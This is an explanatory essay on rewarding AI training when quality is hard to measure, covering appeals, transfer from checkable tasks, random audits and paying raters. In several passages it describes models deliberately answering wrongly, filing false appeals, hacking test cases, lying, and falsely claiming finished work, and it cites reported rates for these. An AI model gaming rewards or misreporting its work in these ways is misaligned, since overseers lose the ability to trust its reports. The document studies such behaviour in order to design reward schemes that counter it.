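
A proper scoring rule rewards a model for honestly reporting q, its chance of being right, but the model can also change q. An honest model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0, it scores a perfect 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness and prove that its weight must be above 1 to remove this incentive at every value of q. With a weight of 2, the honest attempt averages 1.39, while the deliberate error still scores 1.

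This training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The confidence figures came from a simple readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment didn't test confidence stated in words.

### A right of appeal

A theoretical proposal has no Y, because nobody can say whether it was right. But a model can still forecast what a reviewer will later decide, such as whether a task is impossible or has no usable grading method. A proposal from August 2026 builds on this by giving the model a *right of appeal*.

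At any point in a task, the model may stop and appeal by reporting that it can't do the task or that the grader is wrong. It has to attach something checkable, such as evidence that a file is missing, or ask the one question whose answer would let it continue. It also states the probability that the appeal will succeed. The Brier score of that probability is the reward for the words of the appeal only, so it doesn't affect how training treats the rest of the work. A separate judge decides the easy cases and passes difficult ones to more expensive judges, the last of which is a human. If the judge upholds the appeal, the trainer resets the episode, and the failed work earns neither reward nor penalty. If the judge rejects it, the ordinary reward stands. If the last judge can't decide, the trainer can record the episode as unresolved and leave it out of the update.

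Suppose the laboratory asks the model to analyse trial data but forgets to include the data. If the model can't appeal, inventing plausible numbers may be its only way to earn a reward. If it can appeal, and it names the missing file and gives the appeal a 95% chance of success, it gets a Brier score of 0.9975 if the judge upholds the appeal and 0.0975 if the judge rejects it. The laboratory also learns that the prompt is broken.

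The obvious risk is false appeals. The Brier score discourages overconfidence in a bad appeal, but not the appeal itself. A hopeless appeal with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect score when it fails, just as the deliberately wrong answer did. A model that expects to fail also has an incentive to seek a reset. The laboratory could add a fee for rejected appeals, though the proposal doesn't include one. Ignoring the Brier score, if failure earns −1, a reset counts as 0 and a rejected appeal loses a further k, an appeal is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above k/(1 + k). A fee of 0.25 sets that threshold at 20%.

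*Missed appeals* are harder to notice because they leave no record, and if the model can lose reward only by appealing, it may learn never to appeal. The proposal lets the trainer force an appeal at a random point, ask the model for the appeal's chance of success, and penalise the model if it gives a high figure for an appeal it hadn't filed. It also lets the trainer plant tasks that are known to be impossible and penalise the model for not appealing. The model might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those, so the random forced appeals have to continue. The laboratory could similarly plant hard but solvable tasks to catch false appeals.

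The scheme is untested. The experiments on stated confidence support one part of it, but they used questions with known answers. In an appeal, the model learns to predict the judge, so its forecasts can be perfectly calibrated to a judge who is wrong. This is a small problem when the model claims that a file is missing, but a serious one when it claims that nobody can grade a proposal. A judge can confirm that the laboratory has no accepted measure, but not that a slightly different proposal would have been equally hard to score.

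The laboratory should therefore use appeals for faulty tasks and, where it can, choose between scored and unscored work itself instead of leaving the choice to the model. It can ask for an experiment in some prompts and for theory in others, and calculate advantages separately for each prompt. A theoretical answer to an experiment prompt then fails the task, while all answers to a theory prompt get the same payment and so cause no update. If some prompts must leave the choice open, the laboratory can mask the unscored proposals and track how common they become. A steady rise would suggest that the model is moving away from work that anyone can check, even though no individual payment looks wrong.

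## What a model still learns about work it is not scored on

A neutral reward keeps a bad score from making the kidney essays worse, but it also does nothing to improve them. Meanwhile, the same model makes thousands of rewarded attempts at maths. If every developer trained this way, models might become excellent at work that people can check and stay mediocre at everything else. This is the main objection to neutral rewards, and how serious it is depends on whether skill gained on checkable work carries over to other work.

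### "You get what you measure"

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known version of this worry in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, under the heading "You get what you measure". Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, but trial and error can't teach them to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. In another of Christiano's examples, a fall in reported crime is easier to measure than the amount of crime the police prevented.

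Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for any goal with a score. In his account, people respond by building proxies for what they care about and repairing them when they fail, until the systems become too complex to repair. He presents this as a way things could go wrong, not as an experimental result.

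Neutral payment avoids proxy scores, so the laboratory never trains the model to write essays that merely look good. But it doesn't close the gap between measurable and unmeasurable skills and may widen it, because a laboratory that rewarded essays using a proxy score would at least be training the model to write them.

To test the objection, a laboratory could train a model on checkable tasks only. Let M be the model's improvement on those tasks and F the improvement in the true quality of its fuzzy work, both in standard deviations of the original model's results. Then

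T = F / M

measures how much of the skill carries over, provided M is positive. If T is 0.3 and M is 2, the essays improve by 0.6, which readers would probably notice, but they have still fallen 1.4 further behind the maths. If T is negative, maths training makes the essays worse.

Christiano's worry is about the gap, M − F, but a laboratory deciding how to reward essays needs to compare F with the effect of using a stand-in score. If also rewarding the stand-in score would improve the essays by 0.9 in total, that is better than a neutral payment that improves them by 0.6. If it would leave the essays 0.2 worse than they started, the neutral payment is better even when T is zero. Weak transfer is therefore not enough to justify rewarding a doubtful score.

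### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

Some people expect reinforcement learning on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks to improve models at fuzzy tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for this view. It is somewhat plausible, since a model that learns to notice a contradiction in a proof may also notice one in an essay. Checkable work also involves a good deal of unchecked judgement. A programmer must decide how to organise code, and badly organised code is more likely to fail its tests, so the tests indirectly reward good organisation. But they reward only the judgements that affect the result. The choice of findings to show in a chart may matter a lot to a reader without affecting any test.

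Jan Leike is also optimistic. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argued that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, an argument that doesn't depend on this kind of transfer. A reviewer may miss a bug in a large program, but can confirm it once an AI assistant points to the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug. Leike expected the same to hold for alignment research. If he is right, better assistance will let people judge more of the work that trainers now have to leave unscored.

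In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike adds several ways to manage without good research taste. Developers could train a model on examples of good taste. They could also let models try many ideas, including ones that a person with better taste would reject, then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones. Leike says that decisions based on taste take up only a small part of his team's research time, and that Claude models have passed the team's research brainstorming interview since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Passing the interview is some evidence of research judgement, but it doesn't show whether that judgement came from training on checkable tasks, human feedback or research papers.

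The same difficulty applies to the most familiar example of success on a fuzzy task, models' ability to write well. Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing is fuzzy but fairly easy for people to judge, so direct training on human or AI feedback explains the skill better than transfer does. The writing experiments by Wang, Hou and colleagues are consistent with this, since most of the gain came from imitating samples of good writing.

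Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that a trainer could tell whether transfer had worked. Suppose a laboratory wants a model that can design experiments to reveal whether another model is honest. It can't score such designs well, so it trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The model might learn what makes other models honest or dishonest, which would help with the designs, or it might learn the quirks of the existing tests. To find out which, the laboratory would have to judge the designs, but it chose the substitute task because it couldn't do that. Otherwise, it would need a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what the model had learned.

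In a reply to Leike's essay, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of that paper, grants that the link between checkable work and fuzzier judgement is reasonably firm today, and credits human data for it. Mathematicians explain their proofs in ordinary language, so a model can learn what a good explanation of a proof looks like. Pfau argues that as models move beyond what people can do, they will have fewer such human examples to learn from. Training will rely more on people's preferences between outputs, which he considers a much less reliable guide.

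One answer is that a model doesn't need to go far beyond human ability to be useful as a researcher, and that developers can keep collecting examples from human researchers doing the same work. This is convincing as long as people can do the work. It probably applies to the kidney essays, because people have written a great deal about the ethics of markets and the body. It is weaker for research proposals if models start working in areas no human researcher has explored.

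Pfau predicts that T will fall as models pass human level on checkable tasks. The training experiments below use small models, so they can't test this.

Even if skill does carry over, a model may not use it as the trainer intended. Training on questions with right answers could teach a model to get things right, or to produce whatever the marker will accept. Both habits earn the same reward while the marker is accurate, but they can lead to different essays. A model with the second habit might use its improved reasoning to make a weak argument harder to fault, which would help persuade readers without serving them.

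### What the experiments have found

Many tests of transfer use only tasks with checkable answers. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compared five ways of training models on maths, using tests that included GPQA (science questions) and LogiQA (logic puzzles), both of which have right answers. A gain on these two tests shows that maths training helps with other checkable problems, but gives little evidence about whether it helps with essays.

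*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes much closer to the laboratory's question. It separated the prompts a model is trained on from the source of its rewards, which trainers usually change together. The prompts ranged from maths problems to open-ended chat, and the rewards came from either a checker or a reward model. The experiments used Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

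Improvement in maths and code hardly depended on the prompts or on whether a checker or a reward model scored the answers. Models that practised on chat prompts with a reward model improved almost as much as those that practised on maths with a checker. Open-ended answers stopped improving with a checker, whatever the prompts, but improved more with a reward model, and the gain was larger the more open-ended the prompts were. This pattern held across the different models, reward models and judges.

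This is direct evidence against relying on transfer from checkable work. It suggests that training with a checker improves open-ended answers only to a limited extent, and that training with a stand-in score produces better answers with little loss in maths.

However, the gain in maths is better supported than the gain on open-ended answers. Maths answers are right or wrong, so it is fairly safe to conclude that training on chat helped with maths, though it is less clear why. The training may have taught general reasoning, or it may have brought out maths ability that the models already had, as random rewards seem to do in some Qwen models. The open-ended answers were judged by models that, like the reward models, had learned from preference data, and the paper acknowledges that both carry the biases of that data. If both give higher scores to the same features, such as a confident tone or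 a tidy layout, part of the measured gain may come from this shared bias.

Suppose training with a checker raises the true quality of essays by 2 points without changing their style. Training with a reward model raises quality by 1 point and also changes the style in a way that adds 3 points to the judge's score. The judge's score then rises by 4 points with the reward model and 2 with the checker, although training with the checker produced better essays. These numbers are invented, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal when their panel judged medical answers without the rubrics.

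A levelling-off can also hide improvement, since the checker-trained models may have gone on reasoning more carefully in ways the judges didn't notice. The experiment therefore shows that reward models are better at producing what preference-trained judges like. That may be close to what users want from everyday chat, but it may not be what they want from an essay on a disputed moral question. The experiment also left out long tasks in which a model acts over many steps, so it doesn't cover most of what a researcher does.

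*R2-Write* (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, with counterparts that answer directly. Reasoning, the skill an optimist would most expect to carry over, improved scores on the writing tests WritingBench and HelloBench, but much less than on two maths tests. T in the formula therefore looks positive but well below 1. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks, because DeepSeek-R1 also learned from reward models. The size of the writing gain is also uncertain because language models grade both writing tests.

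The small gain in writing fits what Leike reports from Anthropic. His best guess is that his team made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks because the ones they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, the result may partly reflect which tasks people find easy to label. A task that an expert can judge quickly may not need much reasoning, while planning a year of research probably does.

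Training on checkable tasks can also spread bad habits. Leike recalls worrying behaviour in several early models with heavy reinforcement learning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often hacked its test cases, and OpenAI's o3, which lied a lot. Bowkis and colleagues cite more recent figures from the developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A model that claims success whenever a checker can't catch it would be a poor choice for writing research proposals. But these figures come from finished products, which went through many kinds of training, so they don't show that checkable rewards caused the behaviour. Leike also reports that later models behaved much better even as reinforcement learning expanded, and that fairly simple additions to the training data fixed some of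 the problems. His main evidence for this is automated auditing, in which a language model does the grading.

When Rentschler and Roberts rewarded answers for keeping to a given text, reading accuracy fell. This remains the clearest case of harm to an ordinary skill.

### Testing for transfer without a judge's score

The laboratory can measure the effect on its own model by saving a copy before maths training begins, then having the old and new versions write essays on the same questions for readers who don't know which version wrote which. To attribute a difference to the rewards, it also needs a control, made by training the same starting model on the same problems with another method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) made this kind of comparison between reinforcement learning and training on worked examples.

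Readers who disagree about what makes a good kidney essay may still agree that certain flaws make one worse. Leike's talk describes a test based on such flaws. Someone plants a subtle flaw in a piece of writing, and an evaluator sees only the original or only the altered version and has to say whether it contains the flaw. Leike wanted to find out whether AI assistance helps people evaluate, but the laboratory could give the same task to its model before and after maths training. If the model gets better at spotting a conclusion that doesn't follow in an essay on ethics, some of its reasoning skill has carried over from maths, and this result doesn't depend on anyone's taste in essays.

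A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an evaluator might learn to recognise altered text without understanding what is wrong with it. The laboratory could guard against this by making harmless changes to some of the originals. The test would still cover only criticism, and skill at criticism doesn't guarantee interesting writing.

For research proposals, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the model on finished projects whose results appeared too late to be in its training data. The laboratory could give each version of its model the early notes from a project and ask it to choose the next experiment or predict the outcome. This measures something closer to research judgement than a writing test does, though the sample is biased towards projects that somebody thought worth finishing.

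The results should be on a graded scale, because a count of usable proposals can hide improvement. If researchers would use only proposals that deserve at least 7 out of 10, and a model's proposals improve from 2 to 4 to 6, the count stays at zero and shows no transfer.

If the model's essays get worse, the laboratory can respond without scoring them. It can apply the KL penalty to essay prompts, which pulls the model's essay-writing back towards its earlier state. It can also add essays by good human writers to the training for the model to imitate. Somebody has to choose those essays, and on a disputed question the selection should include writers who disagree. These remedies can protect the model's existing skill, and imitation may add to it. To reward essays for being better than those examples, the laboratory would need a way to measure the difference.

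## Paying for measurement as a separate task

The laboratory can pay a person or another model to measure how good its research proposals are, instead of guessing. Measurement is expensive and can go wrong too, so the laboratory has to decide what to measure, how to turn the results into rewards, and how to pay the measurer.

### Measuring outputs and building instruments

The laboratory might commission measurements of *particular outputs*. It could pay an expert to audit a proposal, pay a team to carry out the experiment or replicate its result, or wait to see what comes of the idea. Each measurement would cover only that proposal, so next month's proposals would need new ones.

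Alternatively, it might commission an *instrument*, a procedure that other people can apply to new outputs, such as a set of questions for reviewers with rules for scoring the answers. The commission should include evidence that the scores track the intended quality, because it is easy to write a questionnaire whose scores don't.

Suppose a pilot study of one proposal costs £5,000, and paying a reviewer to score it with the instrument costs £50. Piloting 100 proposals a month would cost £500,000 a month. Testing the instrument against 100 pilots costs £500,000 once, and scoring 100 proposals a month with it then costs £5,000 a month. The instrument is far cheaper if it stays valid, but the laboratory can't test it without first measuring some outputs directly, and it will have to repeat the test as training changes the proposals.

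### When seeing the reward costs something

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program sees every reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version in which it sees a reward only if it pays a fee, the *query cost*. The reward counts whether or not the program looks at it. The aim is to maximise

total reward − query cost × number of rewards seen

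Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a trial of two cheap medical treatments in which doctors' assessments cost £5,000 for each extra patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point, knowing which is better is worth less than the £5,000 needed to assess another patient.

When the program repeatedly chooses between the same few options, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for when to stop. The program should pay only if

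query cost × looks needed to change the decision < α × expected loss from deciding now

where α is a constant that the designer sets. If it would take about 40 more assessments to change the decision between the treatments, the left side is £200,000. If deciding now has an expected loss of £150,000 and α is 1, the trial should stop.

The fee also slows learning. In the worst case, the total loss over n choices grows like n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards can be seen for free. For a million choices, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. When two options are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one loses little, but telling them apart requires paying the full fee many times.

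Some standard algorithms never pay to see a reward. An optimistic algorithm, for example, acts as if its most hopeful estimate of the rewards were true. If it were true, measuring would waste money, so the algorithm never measures and never corrects the estimate. Schulze and Evans therefore built BAMCP++, a planner that simulates possible futures, including what the program would do differently after seeing a reward. On 25 small random problems it earned 60.2 points on average, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that measures the reward for each action the first N times and 48.5 for a version of the stopping rule above. On the hardest problem they tried, however, the simple rule beat the planner by 42.9 to 32.9, probably because the planner couldn't simulate enough futures. A fixed quota of measurements for each kind of output may therefore be a reasonable start for the laboratory.

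Schulze and Evans also show that some rewards aren't worth observing. If a program passes through the same three states whatever it does, the rewards in those states can't affect its choice. Likewise, if every proposal contains the same safety statement, measuring the statement won't help the laboratory decide which proposals to encourage.

In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), a program paid to observe its situation rather than to observe its reward. During training, it came to rely less on paid measurements and more on its own estimates. Relying on estimates saves money, but an estimate of quality is a stand-in score, so the laboratory would still need occasional measurements to check it.

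### When some rewards are never seen

Sometimes the reward can't be observed, even if someone pays to measure it. Researchers model this with a *monitored Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. The monitored version adds a second process, the *monitor*, which determines whether the program sees each reward or a blank.

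*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. A program sees a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. If it starts with equally high estimates for both coins, it walks to the nearer one without pushing the button. It never sees that coin's value, so its estimate stays high and it keeps taking the small coin.

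Their solution is to explore without relying on estimates of reward. The program regularly seeks out the action it has tried least, and otherwise does what seems best. They tested it in small grid worlds with several kinds of monitor, including one that hid rewards at random and one that penalized the program each time it observed a reward. Of the six methods they compared, only theirs found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting.

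*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) added rewards that stay hidden forever. Suppose a program can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to something it can never see, which might be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The paper's algorithm spends a limited number of episodes trying to uncover rewards, then treats any reward it has never seen as the worst possible, so it takes the gold. It beat the method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. The guaranteed learning time is inversely proportional to the chance of seeing a reward, so a monitor that works 5% of the time can make learning about 20 times slower.

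Assuming the worst is sensible when there may be a snake, but if the laboratory did so, it would give every theoretical proposal the lowest possible reward, and the model would learn to stop writing them.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) compared three ways of handling missing rewards. They simulated a robot that waters plants and can take a penalty of 0.2 per step to see its rewards. When they counted missing rewards as zero, the robot learned to take the penalty all the time. When they left missing rewards out of training, it learned to take the penalty whenever it watered a plant. A robot that predicted missing rewards from those it had seen learned to water the plants without taking the penalty.

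Masking resembles leaving out the blanks, so it may also distort behaviour if a model can choose whether somebody measures its work. Prediction has a different weakness. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that a robot can wrongly apply what it learned in places with a monitor to places without one.

No algorithm can help if nothing observable depends on the reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes this limit precise for rewards that a program never perceives directly. The essay's example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The robot can learn the task because it can find out which is heavier by experiment. But if two situations differ only in their rewards, no experiment can show which one the program is in. A pilot study can reveal something about the value of the laboratory's proposals, but no study can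 do the same for the depth of a kidney essay, at least until somebody says what a reader could observe in a deeper one.

### Paying by random audit

The laboratory can keep the model from influencing what gets measured by drawing outputs at random after the model has written them. Let q be the probability of an audit, b the neutral payment and m the quality that an audit would find. The laboratory pays

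- b for an output that it doesn't audit
- b + (m − b)/q for an output that it audits

The average payment is

(1 − q) × b + q × (b + (m − b)/q) = b + (m − b) = m

On average, therefore, the output earns what it would have earned if the laboratory measured everything. Survey statisticians call the division by q *inverse-probability weighting*. If each person has a 5% chance of being in a survey, each answer represents 20 people. Using this method to combine audits with a neutral payment is a natural extension, but not an established training recipe.

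Suppose b is 0.5 and a proposal has a quality of 0.8. With an audit probability of 5%, the proposal earns 0.5 if the laboratory doesn't audit it and 0.5 + 0.3/0.05 = 6.5 if it does. The standard deviation of the payment is

|m − b| × √((1 − q)/q) = 0.3 × √19 ≈ 1.3

which is more than four times the difference between the proposal's quality and the neutral payment. The noise grows quickly as audits become rarer:

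| Audit probability | Payment if audited | Average payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 6.5 | 0.8 | 1.31 |
| 1% | 30.5 | 0.8 | 2.98 |

At a 5% audit rate, the average payments for proposals like this one and proposals of quality 0.6 differ by 0.2, but in training it takes about 190 proposals of each kind before that difference is twice its standard error. A few large payments can also move the policy far in the wrong direction before other payments correct it.

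#### Why the probabilities matter

If every output has the same chance of an audit, the laboratory can get the same average update more simply by using b as the baseline. Unaudited outputs then have an advantage of zero, and audited ones have an advantage of m − b. Dividing by q only makes the steps larger in this case, but it is essential when audit probabilities differ. If the laboratory audits half of its medical proposals and 5% of the others, omitting the division would give each medical proposal ten times as much influence, on average, as each of the others.

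The laboratory must also know the true audit probabilities. Suppose its reviewers choose what to audit and favour promising work, auditing 8% of proposals with a quality of 0.8 and 2% of those with a quality of 0.2. If the laboratory assumes 5% for both, the good proposals earn 0.98 on average and the poor ones 0.38. Using the real figures removes both overpayments. The laboratory cannot correct the payment for a kind of proposal that reviewers never audit, because it always earns b.

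*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods for combining human labels with model predictions assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. Choosing audits based on those results, for example by checking more of whatever has been disappointing, breaks that assumption. The laboratory can still choose audits this way, but it has to set and record each selection probability before the draw and use a method designed for such choices.

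The training code can undo this. If it caps rewards at 1, a proposal with a quality of 0.8 receives an average reward of only 0.525 at a 5% audit rate. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if the laboratory audits only one proposal in a group of four, that proposal's advantage is +1.73 whether its quality is 0.8 or 0.51. Random auditing therefore needs an algorithm that skips this division, such as Dr. GRPO.

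#### Reducing the noise

A stand-in score can make payments under random auditing less noisy without changing their average. The laboratory replaces the constant b with the output's stand-in score f and pays f + (m − f)/q after an audit. If f is 0.7 for the proposal with a quality of 0.8, the standard deviation of the payment falls from 1.31 to 0.44. If the model learns to raise its stand-in score without improving quality, the audits correct for this on average. A worthless proposal with a stand-in score of 0.9 earns 0.9 − 0.9/0.05 = −17.1 when the laboratory audits it. The model may still exploit the stand-in for a while before an audit catches it.

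Statisticians use the same idea, called *prediction-powered inference*, to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap predicted ones. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to training language models and identifies a limit. As long as the method stays unbiased, the variance of the update can't fall below a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels, except in the special case where the cheap labels carry the same information as the human ones. Adding cheap labels doesn't lower this floor, and halving the remaining standard deviation takes four times as many human labels.

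Frankel and colleagues therefore let some bias through. With unlimited cheap labels, the ideal weight on the human correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias in the cheap labels' update and S is the variance that the cheap labels can't explain. If B is 0.1, S is 1 and there are 100 human labels, a is 0.5, and the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased method. With 10,000 human labels, a rises to 0.99 because the trainer can afford to remove almost all the bias. In their experiments, which used models of up to 3 billion parameters, this method did better than earlier ones when human labels were scarce.

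Deliberate bias is risky in a reward that a model will be trained to maximise. The bias may grow as the model learns to exploit it, and the trainer has to estimate it from the same few human labels. The laboratory could accept a little bias in a short training run, but it should keep some audits out of training to check whether quality is still rising.

Random auditing helps most when a sound measurement exists but is too expensive to use on every output. If an audit is just one reviewer's opinion of a kidney essay, the average payment only reflects that opinion. Slow measurements are also hard to use as rewards. If a pilot takes six months, the policy that wrote the proposal will have changed long before the result arrives, so the result is more useful for testing an instrument.

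### Paying the measurer

Pay for measurement should reward accuracy, never favourable results. If reviewers get more work when they give high marks, the marks will tend to rise, and random auditing will magnify the error. At a 5% audit rate, a mark that is 0.1 too high adds 2 points to the payment for that proposal. The same rule applies when a model does the measuring, and the economic case for separating jobs is a reason not to let a model grade work that it is rewarded for.

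If the laboratory will eventually learn whether a pilot succeeded, it can ask reviewers for the probability of success and pay them by the Brier score. But if it runs only the pilots that reviewers recommend, it won't discover when reviewers reject good ideas. It should therefore also run a few pilots chosen at random.

When outcomes take too long to appear, the laboratory can hide items with known answers among the real ones. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact*, a study of fact-checking. They asked specialists, each with at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author, to check claims in long AI-written research reports on the specialists' own fields. About a quarter of the claims were planted, and the specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

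The researchers planted errors by altering genuine sentences, for example by citing the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. This was much easier than checking a claim from scratch, because they only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. They also planted sound claims, choosing narrow ones that a cited source clearly supported.

Even with a financial incentive, the specialists did not produce reliable labels. They judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. In the main test set, 120 of the 143 planted claims contained an error, so somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have missed at least 33 of the 120 errors.

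The 84% figure also shows why plain accuracy is a poor basis for pay. A reviewer who guessed that most planted items were wrong could earn a bonus by rejecting everything. A safer formula is

score = share of errors caught + share of sound items accepted − 1

A reviewer who rejects everything, accepts everything or guesses at random scores zero on average. One who catches 7 of 10 errors and accepts 9 of 10 sound items scores 0.6. Someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run will often catch only 6 or 7 in a sample of 10, so the laboratory should pool results over several batches before it adjusts anyone's pay.

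### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the labels with a procedure they call *audit-then-score*. An AI system, the challenger, checks every claim. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it must submit a verdict with evidence. An auditor then judges whether this case is stronger than the reasoning on file and, if so, changes the label. The challenger is scored against the labels only after this audit.

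The specialists acted as auditors of their own earlier labels in three rounds, each with a stronger challenger. Their accuracy on the planted claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. In a replay of the data, Huang and colleagues also tested what would have happened if the specialists had audited only a random share of the disagreements:

| Share audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
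|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing three quarters of the disagreements ended up almost as accurate as auditing all of them. The number of claims that needed a specialist fell from 621 in the original labelling to 361, 247 and 182 in the three audit rounds, which together took about a third of the total expert time.

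The specialists corrected 22.4% of the planted claims after seeing a correct challenge and kept the right answer on another 13.3% despite an incorrect one, so they weren't simply deferring to the challenger. But they abandoned a right answer after an incorrect challenge on 2.8%, which is about one in six of the cases where the specialist was initially right and the challenger wrong. These challengers had no training in winning disputes. Under audit-then-score, a challenger's score goes up whenever the auditor accepts its case, so training on that score could teach it to persuade auditors even when it is wrong. The laboratory should instead reward challengers for their verdicts on planted claims.

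In a further 11.2% of cases, the specialist and the challenger were both wrong. Disagreement triggers the audit, so the procedure tends to leave these shared errors uncorrected. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the errors AI systems make on their own, so 90.9% isn't a reliable estimate of accuracy on the other claims.

The study only covered whether the scientific literature supports a claim. An auditor can settle that by reading papers, but reading papers won't settle whether people should be free to sell a kidney.

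### Who measures the measurer?

If auditors check the reviewers who check a model's work, somebody ought to check the auditors too. Adding levels is affordable if each one checks only a sample of the level below. Suppose a cheap reviewer reads 10,000 proposals at £1 each, a better one rechecks 5% of them at £10 each, and an expert rechecks 5% of those at £100 each. The three levels cost £10,000, £5,000 and £2,500. If the pattern continued, each further level would cost half as much as the last.

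More levels don't help if every level makes the same mistake. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested their checking system on SciFact, an older fact-checking collection of scientific claims, and it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After examining the disagreements, they raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Many of the old labels may well have been wrong, but examining only the disagreements can never lower the score, because it misses cases where the system and the label are both wrong. An auditor should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases in which everyone agrees.

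The regress ends only when a check doesn't depend on another judgement of the same kind. For example, an idea can fail in a pilot study whatever reviewers thought of it, and a planted error is known because somebody put it there. Both checks have weaknesses, since a good idea can fail in a badly run pilot and planted errors may not resemble real ones, but these differ from a reviewer's weaknesses.

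Researchers can also end the regress by stipulating that one judge is correct. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard judge". It uses that model's verdicts to train smaller judges and to evaluate the models that learn from them. This is a clean way to study how errors spread from a judge to the model it trains, but it can't show whether the strong model's verdicts track quality.

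### Before the scores become rewards

An instrument can be useful for research long before it is safe to use as a reward. A score that merely correlates with quality may help the laboratory choose which proposals to read first. Goodhart's law applies once the score becomes a reward, so the laboratory should require more evidence before using it that way.

The instrument's builders should first write down what it measures and what result would count against it. They should then test it on proposals they didn't use to build it and compare it with crude measures such as word count. The instrument isn't worth buying if it predicts pilot results no better than word count does.

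The test needs more pilots than one might expect. If a reviewer's marks have a correlation of 0.5 with the results of 20 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the marks could be almost useless or very good. With 100 pilots, the interval narrows to about 0.34 to 0.63. Testing several instruments makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. If the laboratory tests ten worthless instruments on the same 20 pilots, the best will typically show a correlation of about 0.35, so the laboratory has to test the best one again on new pilots.

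Passing this test shows that the instrument works on proposals the current model writes. The laboratory should next train a disposable copy of the model on the instrument's scores and, at several points in the run, measure the quality of some of its proposals directly through pilot studies or blind expert audits. If the scores rise while measured quality levels off or falls, the instrument has failed as a reward, however well it predicted quality before training. Rentschler and Roberts's evaluator would have passed a short version of this trial and failed a longer one, so the trial should last at least as long as the planned training.

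An instrument that passes can replace the neutral payment for the kind of proposal the laboratory tested it on. Random audits should continue, with a rule set in advance for returning to the neutral payment if the scores and audit results diverge. Changes to the instrument also need checking. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts in their collection, because repeated updates can fit the labels to the tendencies of the systems that proposed them.

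The laboratory can pay the instrument's builders partly on delivery and partly on how well the instrument predicts results they haven't seen. It shouldn't base their pay on how high the model scores, or on passing a test they can retake, since they could keep adjusting the instrument until it passed by luck.

For the kidney essays, the laboratory can commission an instrument that measures something narrower, whether an essay avoids invalid steps. Its builders could use Leike's planted-flaw test, with essays on both sides of the question, to check whether reviewers using the instrument can spot such steps. If the instrument also passes the trial with a disposable copy, the laboratory can reward essays for avoiding these errors, on a pass-or-fail basis, and keep the payment neutral on everything else.

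## Collecting human judgements and paying raters

The laboratory has no measure for most of what matters in a kidney essay and no clear idea of how to commission one, but it can still ask people what they think. It doesn't have to turn their answers into rewards, and it may not know for years how to use them, so it should collect them in a form that keeps as much information as possible.

### Four ways to ask

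Every form of question throws something away.

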